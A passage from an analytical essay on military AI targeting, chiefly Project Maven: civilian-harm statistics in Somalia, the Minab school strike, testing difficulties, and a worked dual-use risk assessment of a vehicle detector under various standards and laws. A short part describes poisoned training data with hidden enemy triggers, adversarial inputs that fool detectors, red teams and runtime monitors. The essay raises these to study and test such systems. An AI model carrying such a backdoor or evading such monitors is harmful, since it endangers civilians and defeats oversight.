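If this account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle that people had missed. This was not a perception error, and a benchmark would count it as a success. But the decision to attack depended on who was inside and what they intended to do, which a vehicle detector can't determine.

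Better detection can increase harm if commanders decide what to attack in the same way as before. Suppose ten civilian vehicles pass near a raid, observers notice half of them, and commanders wrongly attack 20% of the vehicles they know about. They attack one vehicle on average. If software detects all ten, they attack two on average, even though every detection is correct.

Military records may not show whether AI contributed to a strike. In February 2024, the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a senior technology official said computer vision had helped find them. The military later acknowledged killing one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A spokesperson first told Airwars there was no indication of AI use in that strike, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those the official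 had described.

Airwars has also read hundreds of US reviews of civilian harm and found that they don't examine the technology behind the choice of target. Records like these can't be used to calculate an error rate for the software. To do that, investigators would need to know, for every strike, what the software detected, which version was running, what people decided and what they later found at the site.

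### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also compared civilian harm in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven's introduction. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, the Airwars version of the article, places its arrival at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives the counts of alleged US strikes and the resulting harm:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
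| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the earlier period. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19 of the 54 additional deaths.

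The rise in the rate could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The rate rose by six percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of four points to a rise of 17.

Other counts support the increase in strikes but not the exact numbers. US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, reported 47 strikes in 2018 (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, 2019) and 63 in 2019 (DeCamp, *US Bombs Somalia for 81st Time This Year*, 2026). Its two-year total of 110 is well below Airwars' 153, probably because Airwars includes alleged strikes that the military hasn't confirmed.

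The death counts are harder to reconcile. The minimums for the two periods add up to 104, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of only 91 for the whole campaign since 2007. That estimate covers only strikes that the United States has declared or that Airwars considers likely to be American, so the higher count may include more doubtful cases. According to an article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, people who ignore such distinctions can misread trends in Airwars' data.

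An even bigger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

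The rules alone could produce the figures. Suppose, for example, that Maven has no effect, and that 5% of strikes harm civilians under the strict rules and 20% under the loose ones.

| | Strikes under strict rules | Strikes under loose rules | Strikes that harm civilians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two years before Maven | 24 | 40 | 1.2 + 8 = 9.2, or 14% |
| Two years after | 0 | 153 | 30.6, or 20% |

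That is one in seven before and one in five after, close to what Airwars found. The example shows that the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from Maven's, though it doesn't prove that the rules caused the rise. The dates also don't reliably show when people used the software, because the operators in Somalia disconnected it at first.

Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw conclusions while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. His narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, is better supported. The counts don't show that it increased harm per strike either. Maven may have contributed to the number of strikes, since one of its aims was to find more targets faster, but looser rules would also have increased that number.

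A better comparison would use strikes made with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules. Newer data probably won't allow this, because Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm last year. It still announces strikes, and had reported at least 104 in Somalia in 2026 by the end of November (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

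### The argument that AI makes strikes more accurate

Supporters of Maven argue that people make terrible targeting mistakes without AI. During the US withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a drone strike carried out without Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later wrote that those people would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Another member, who had witnessed a "friendly fire" attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken that shot because it could have recognised patterns that people missed.

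The best evidence for this view is a case where the military directly compared a human analyst with Maven. Just before a drone strike, the analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. In Somalia, an algorithm found a person hiding in bushes during a live raid before any human screener did.

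Software could therefore help even if it is less accurate than people on average. If analysts miss 16% of objects, software misses 40%, and their misses are independent, both will miss only

0.16 × 0.40 = 6.4%

The gain would be smaller in practice because a vehicle under trees is hard for both to detect. Analysts would also have to separate the useful detections from the false ones.

These stories are weaker evidence than they seem, because people tell them when the software succeeds. Testing the claim about Kabul would require running the detectors on video from that strike and many others, then counting the civilians found, the civilians missed and the false alarms. Maven did worse than humans in the tests that Bloomberg reported, although one of the supporters told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

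Kraus thinks AI can clearly save lives by spotting civilians, but finds it unclear whether AI reduces civilian deaths overall, because faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. If AI cut civilian deaths per strike by 30% but doubled the number of strikes, total civilian deaths would rise by 40%.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites the UN and Iranian officials as saying that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the New York Times cited US officials as saying that an ongoing investigation had found the United States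 responsible.

The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, so a record made before then would have been correct to list it as part of the base.

The Los Angeles Times later found problems with the US military's ageing target databases. According to the headline of The Decoder's summary of that investigation, the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. On this account, the main failure was a stale or incomplete record, not a perception error such as software labelling a current image of a playground as a vehicle park.

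Accounts of AI's role conflict. Critics cited by the Arms Control Association claim that overreliance on AI caused targeting errors in Iran. The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026) attributes the pace of the campaign, with more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, to AI. It also quotes the view that people failed to update a database and a fast system made that failure lethal. Manson, however, told Hendrix that the military was using Maven in Iran, with both computer vision and a language model, but that hitting so many targets "doesn't have to be because of AI". These accounts do not establish that software selected the school or that an image classifier mislabelled it.

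A better classifier might therefore have made no difference. Perfect detection of vehicles or missile launchers would not have corrected the target record for a building. Even software that classified buildings might have failed, because a school that used to be part of a base can look like the rest of the base from above. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. If one target record in 1,000 were dangerously out of date, about 13 of those targets would have had such a record, however accurate the image recognition was.

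Other software, such as a program that compares new satellite images with old ones, might have flagged the wall. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic check against services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. They would still have to do so before the strike. At 1,000 targets a day, reviewing each record for ten minutes would take 167 hours, or a full working day for 21 analysts.

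### Why military systems are harder to test

Developers of driverless cars can collect millions of pictures of pedestrians, but pictures of an enemy's newest missile launcher are rare, and those that exist may all come from the same kind of satellite. Training one Maven algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labelled images. When the Maven team tried to build a submarine detector, it found that the hard drives on the navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission. Developers can fill gaps with artificial images, but a test on similar images may then measure only how well the model recognises artificial versions of the objects.

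War also changes what targets look like. Maven had trouble with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets, and a wrecked tank matters to a commander for a different reason than a working one. Early exercises were much simpler. In late 2020, soldiers used satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open at an army base in North Carolina, according to C4ISRNET. "Tank" was the right answer in the exercise, but on a battlefield an inflatable tank is a decoy, so the same detection would be a false alarm.

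Enemies adapt to the system, which weather and pedestrians do not. Suppose a detector misses 10% of vehicles in the open and 60% of those under cover, and vehicles spend a fifth of their time under cover. The overall miss rate is

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%

If the enemy learns about the weakness and keeps its vehicles under cover four-fifths of the time, the miss rate becomes 50%, even though the software has not changed. An estimate based on how often each condition occurred last month can therefore be wrong as soon as the enemy reacts to the system.

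The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study of how the US Air Force tests AI, covers both natural shifts and deliberate deception. Testing on held-back data and in realistic conditions can reveal many problems caused by natural shifts, such as freezing weather or dirt on a sensor. It may miss tampering with the training data that affects the model only when an enemy later uses a specific trigger, because testers can't try every possible trigger.

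The National Academies therefore recommend "red teams", groups that play the enemy and look for weaknesses, along with monitors that check the system while it runs. Testers can make the model fail on purpose to see whether the monitor detects the failure. This tests the monitor only against failures the testers thought of, so they still need the red team to suggest others.

Ground truth is also hard to establish after a strike. The explosion may destroy the evidence, and investigators often can't visit the site. In Somalia, Amnesty International disputed the US military's claim that it had killed no civilians, while US Africa Command said that the armed group al-Shabaab had pressured civilians into making false claims. Experts told The Intercept (2019) that relaxed targeting standards may lead the military to count dead civilians as combatants. If the military relies on the same mistaken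 belief to choose whom to attack and to classify the dead, its records will make the targeting look more accurate than it was.

Secrecy prevents outsiders from resolving these disputes. Maven's budget is classified, and the programme has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests for years. There is good reason not to publish the conditions in which a detector fails, since an enemy could use them. But an independent tester with security clearance could check the results without publishing the details.

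Faster targeting leaves less time to catch mistakes. Language models have raised the number of targets that Maven can process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day, according to GZERO Media (2026). Commanders still make the final decision, but Manson warns that their ability to cross-check is eroding. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Reviewing 100 targets takes 33 minutes at 20 seconds each, but more than eight hours at five minutes each. A test that gives analysts plenty of time can't measure how many errors they would catch at the faster pace.

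The Pentagon has an office for independent testing under realistic conditions, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. A 2023 directive made it responsible for checking whether the autonomous weapons it oversees had met standards for testing, including testing against possible enemy action. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The cut doesn't show that the quality of tests fell, and the armed services also run their own, but it left fewer independent people to check them. Maven has since become a permanent programme across the US military.

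## How should risk be assessed when one system has civilian and military uses?

Suppose a program finds vehicles in drone video and labels each one "car", "lorry", "bus" or "military vehicle". A city uses it to count traffic. An army uses the same program to propose targets, which officers then accept or reject. The benchmark score is identical in both cases, but a mistake that barely changes a traffic count could get a lorry driver killed. An assessor therefore has to take each use separately:

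1. State the use and the operating conditions.
2. List the possible harms and who would bear them.
3. Measure the error rates in each condition, with their uncertainty.
4. Trace what people do with the output.
5. Set limits on use, and rules for when to stop.
6. Reassess after any change of model, sensor, place or purpose.

### The two uses and their harms

"Detecting vehicles from the air" is too vague to assess. The city might write "count vehicles by class on 40 main roads, from 100 metres up, in dry daylight, to plan traffic lights". The army might write "flag possible military vehicles in one named district, from 1,500 metres up, in daylight, for an officer who has five minutes to review each". With the same camera and lens, a car that is 150 pixels long from 100 metres is 10 pixels long from 1,500 metres, so the city's test results are weak evidence about the army's use.

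Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, recommend a similar level of detail. They would assess each capability, such as navigation or target recognition, instead of asking whether a whole weapon is "autonomous". They point out that a program that only advises people may not count as an autonomous weapon, but using it may still lead to many more civilian deaths.

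The same error has different victims in the two uses:

| Error | Counting traffic | Proposing targets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Civilian lorry labelled "military vehicle" | The total is right, but the lorry count is one too low | The driver and bystanders may die |
| Military vehicle labelled "lorry" | The lorry count is one too high | The vehicle may attack soldiers |
| Civilian car not detected | The total is one too low | An officer may not know that civilians are close to a target |

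A city counting vehicles can also correct its total without finding each error. If it knows that the program misses 5% of vehicles and rarely counts one that isn't there, it can divide the total by 0.95. Knowing that 1% of its strikes hit the wrong vehicle doesn't let an army undo those strikes.

### Error rates in each condition

Suppose the army tests the detector in the conditions it was built for, and then in a snowy district with unfamiliar lorries. The figures in brackets are 95% intervals.

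| | Military vehicles found | Recall | Civilian vehicles flagged | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar conditions | 297 of 300 | 99% (97–99.8%) | 20 of 20,000 | 0.1% (0.06–0.15%) |
| Snowy district | 12 of 20 | 60% (36–81%) | 20 of 2,000 | 1% (0.6–1.5%) |

Now let 100,000 vehicles pass, of which ten are military:

| | Correct proposals | False proposals | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
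| Familiar conditions | about 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Snowy district | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |

As with a police watchlist, the targets are so rare that most of the system's proposals are wrong even in familiar conditions. In snow, it makes ten times as many false proposals.

The intervals matter as much as the averages. In the snowy district, the true figures could be 4 to 8 correct proposals and about 600 to 1,500 false ones. The uncertainty is larger if the 20 military vehicles in the test were 20 pictures of the same two tanks.

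### What people do with a proposal

At five minutes each, officers need about nine hours to review the 110 proposals from familiar conditions. The 1,006 proposals from the snowy district would take them 84 hours. If they still have only nine, each proposal gets 33 seconds. Suppose they wrongly approve 1% of false proposals when they have five minutes, and 5% when they have half a minute:

| | Familiar conditions | Snowy district |
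| --- | --- | --- |
| False proposals | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly approved | 1% | 5% |
| Civilian vehicles approved for attack | 1 | 50 |

The false positive rate rose tenfold, but the number of civilian vehicles approved for attack rose fiftyfold. If each attack kills two people, 100 civilians die in the snowy district. In the city, the same 1,000 errors might make the lorry count too low and leave some traffic lights badly timed. The approval rates are invented, so a real assessment would have to measure them by giving officers a mixture of true and false proposals at the pace they would face in the field.

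The assessor should also find out what the officer sees. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) notes that a wrong label in one frame of a video may do no harm, but one on the only available picture can lead to a wrong prediction. It also warns that skilled users can lose their skills by relying on AI, and advises training them with and without the system.

### Limits, stop rules and reassessment

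Suppose the army decides that officers should approve no more than one civilian vehicle per million that pass. If they wrongly approve 1% of false proposals, the highest acceptable false positive rate f follows from

1,000,000 × f × 0.01 = 1

so f is 0.01%. The detector fails this limit even in familiar conditions, where its rate is 0.1%. The army could raise the confidence threshold and accept more misses, or require a second, independent source before any attack. To show that a new setting meets the limit, the rule of three calls for about 30,000 civilian vehicles without a false proposal, all from the district where the army will use it.

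A stop rule pauses the system when conditions change without anyone noticing. The system should make about one proposal per 1,000 vehicles in familiar conditions and about ten in the snowy district. If the army pauses it whenever it makes five or more proposals per 1,000 vehicles, it will pause needlessly about 0.5% of the time in familiar conditions and catch the change 97% of the time.

The number of proposals, like the call-back rate in breast screening, is a poor measure of recall. A real enemy convoy would also trigger the rule, just when detection matters most. "Stop" should therefore mean that officers stop relying on the proposals and look at the video themselves.

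Different changes call for different amounts of retesting. A new camera or an updated model means repeating the error measurements. So does a new district, which also changes how common military vehicles are and what the local lorries look like. A new purpose means redoing the whole assessment, even if the code is unchanged.

### Which civilian evidence carries over

A city may have used a detector to count millions of vehicles before an army considers using the same system. Some of that experience is useful for assessing the risk of military use.

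| Evidence from traffic counting | Value for proposing targets |
| --- | --- |
| The drone and software run for months without breaking down | Good, if the hardware is the same and nobody jams it |
| The program finds 99% of ordinary vehicles | Some, at the same height and with the same camera |
| It labels 0.1% of civilian vehicles "military" | Some, if vehicles in the district look like the city's |
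| It performs badly in snow | Good, as a warning |
| It finds the few military vehicles that drive through the city | Very little, since nobody was hiding them |
| Planners are satisfied with the counts | None |

A system's failures in civilian use are generally a better guide to its military performance than its successes. A detector that misses lorries in snow on a city street will probably miss them in snow during a war, when smoke and camouflage make the task harder. Finding lorries in the open doesn't show that it can find tanks under netting. An army can therefore use civilian records to rule a product out quickly, but it needs its own tests before approving one.

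### What the standards and laws require

ISO 21448 is an international standard for road vehicles that covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. For example, low sun can dazzle a camera that is working as its makers intended. Under the standard, engineers identify such weaknesses, along with misuse they can reasonably foresee, and reduce the risk from dangerous scenarios, both known and unknown. The idea fits the vehicle detector well, because the detector can label a lorry with a tarpaulin as "military" without any fault. But the standard was written with traffic in mind, not an enemy trying to deceive the sensor.

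UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The army might claim, for example, that the detector flags fewer than one in 10,000 civilian vehicles in the named district by day. It would need test results as evidence, and reasons to believe that the test vehicles resemble those in the district. UL 4600 lists what the case must address and calls for monitoring after release, but it doesn't set an acceptable accident rate. The army can't simply reuse the city's safety case, because the main claim in that case concerns a different use.

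The European Defence Agency's guideline lists risks with the damage each could cause, the qualities to measure and possible remedies. Several match problems found in civilian tests, including test data that don't represent the field, unreliable confidence scores and drift. For rare critical situations, it recommends collecting or simulating examples, however unlikely they are, and monitoring the system after release. It also covers attacks that a city would rarely worry about, such as slightly altering an input so that it looks normal to a person but fools the program. According to the guideline, loose metrics can make a system unsafe and overly strict ones can make it inefficient, but it sets no pass mark and leaves regulation to determine which risks are tolerable.

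The main United States policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, and requires designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that operators must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war and weapon safety rules. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially.

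The vehicle detector might avoid that senior review, because an officer chooses the target. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain that leads to an attack as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version.

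Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member countries to review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare. Kwik (2025) reports in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that few countries carry out these reviews, and that many treat them as a single check just before adoption. Kwik writes that many lawyers think the reviewer need only consider the weapon's normal expected use at that time, and that lawyers disagree about whether software that only advises people needs a review at all. A reviewer examining the vehicle detector would still need error rates from the district.

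The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the detector for both civilian and military use, the Act still applies to the civilian use. Using the detector to count cars wouldn't necessarily make it "high-risk" under the Act, but using it as a safety component in managing road traffic could.

Many of the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, extended the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

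### Can civilian developers foresee military use?

Small and medium-sized companies told Boulanin and colleagues that dual-use concerns were rarely a top priority, and that they felt much less equipped to deal with them than the large AI companies. Students of science and engineering often lacked the vocabulary to connect their work with international security. These findings come from workshops and interviews, so they show that the difficulty is common but don't measure how common.

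A company that looks for possible misuse may still fail to anticipate some of it. OpenAI expected people to use its early language models to produce malware and misleading political content, but was surprised by spam for a dubious medical product. Boulanin and colleagues nevertheless think that developers can identify many risks beyond their usual field if they use the right methods and involve outsiders.

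The developer of the vehicle detector can easily foresee that an army might want to use software for tracking lorries from the air to track tanks. It can't know which district the army will choose, what the lorries there look like or how long officers will have for each decision. But it can publish the heights, cameras and weather conditions it used in testing, and announce every change to the model. The army then has to assess the risks that depend on details only it can know.

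A developer may foresee a use but be unable to control it. Islamic State favoured Toyota's pick-up trucks, and DJI opposed weaponised drones, but they were still used in Ukraine. A contract gives a developer more control than a public statement does, but governments may resist its terms. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon decided to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. When Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, the Pentagon took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive action against it.

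### Does military urgency lower safety thresholds?

A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody must act. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) takes its model for such thresholds from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

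Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers now use the idea of a race with China to justify setting their own, weaker thresholds. They also object that developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" while loosening their meaning. They don't accept that competition makes strict thresholds impossible, because Starr also worked during an arms race.

Their paper is mainly about large general-purpose models, and it doesn't measure a fall in the threshold for any particular weapon. Starr's approach is also hard to apply to the vehicle detector, because people in a district under attack have no say in how many mistaken strikes a foreign army will tolerate, whereas people who live near a nuclear plant can vote and use its electricity.

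Events in 2026 are clearer evidence of urgency than of lower thresholds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the June memorandum as a way to speed up adoption and adapt commercial and open-source technology, while ensuring that systems in the field are robust and controllable. In a letter to the Pentagon, US senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day deadline left enough time to analyse the risks to American troops, including friendly fire. Gallego also warned that enemies could deliberately trigger accidents in hastily fielded systems.

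Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new US command for drones and robots is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The milestones in the article cover guidance, careers, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing. This omission is weak evidence of lower standards, because the memo is one page long and detailed test requirements would normally be elsewhere.

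Delaying deployment can also endanger soldiers. If they would find only three of the ten military vehicles without the detector, a detector that finds six could save some of their lives. An army may have good reason to accept more risk in an emergency, but it should have to admit that it is doing so. If it sets a limit of 0.01% before testing, then raises it to 0.1% because the detector has failed and the deadline is near, it has relaxed its safety standard to save time. Hiring more testers could let it meet the original limit sooner.

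### Are early errors acceptable if the army corrects them?

Kwik gives an invented example in which drones kill several civilians over a month. The drones mistake a pattern in the local traditional clothing for a sign of a target, but only from one angle, and careful testing had missed this error. People now know more about the system, but neither the drones nor the region has changed, so a rule that requires a new review after a modification wouldn't apply.

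Kwik accepts that the first such accidents may be unavoidable, but argues that armies can prevent many later ones through what he calls iterative assessment. Reviewers treat every approval as provisional, keep collecting data after deployment and revise the approval when they learn something new. Units in the field share reports of mistakes, because one platoon may dismiss an accident that is part of a pattern across several platoons.

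Commanders should also respond broadly at first. In the example, they could stop using the drones, or use them only where there are no local civilians. A commander who only avoided people in distinctive clothing would be acting on a guess about the cause.

How soon investigators recognise a pattern of mistaken strikes depends on what share of them they confirm. If they need three confirmed cases, it will take about four mistaken strikes on average when they confirm 80%, but 15 when they confirm only 20%. Kwik concedes that the lower figure may be closer in spirit to current practice, because assessments after an attack mostly measure whether it achieved its military aim and rarely account for civilians. He also expects a formal review to take longer than the month in his example, so he wants commanders to be able to act first.

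The argument also applies less well to errors that testing would reveal. If the army ran the vehicle detector in the snowy district without acting on its proposals, officers would see about 1,000 proposals where they expected 110, and nobody would die. An army that skipped this test couldn't reasonably call the resulting deaths unavoidable. Kwik assumes that armies have already done the testing the law requires, so his case is strongest for failures too rare or too strange for a trial to reveal.

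### Should developers publish the conditions in which a system fails?

Users need to know when a detector fails, but an enemy could use the same information to avoid detection. Conn and colleagues suggest dividing the information between a public database and more detailed records kept by each weapon's developers. The database would list each capability, its uses, the programming techniques behind it and its known risks. The developers' records would cover the weapon's components, tests and training needs, and most of this information would probably stay secret. Developers would be encouraged to add newly discovered risks to the database.

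Whether publishing an error does more good than harm depends partly on the type of error. Revealing that a certain netting hides tanks directly helps the enemy. Publishing the conditions that produce false proposals mainly protects civilians, although an enemy could use them to provoke the kind of accident that Gallego fears.

Whether to publish test results also depends on who can get the software. An enemy can buy a commercial detector and test it on its own tanks, so secrecy would mostly keep the results from cities and honest buyers. Secrecy is more useful for a version that an army has retrained on classified images. Even then, the army could publish a warning that nobody has approved the detector for use in snow. The enemy would learn less from that than from a list of effective camouflage nets, and an allied army would know not to rely on the detector in winter.
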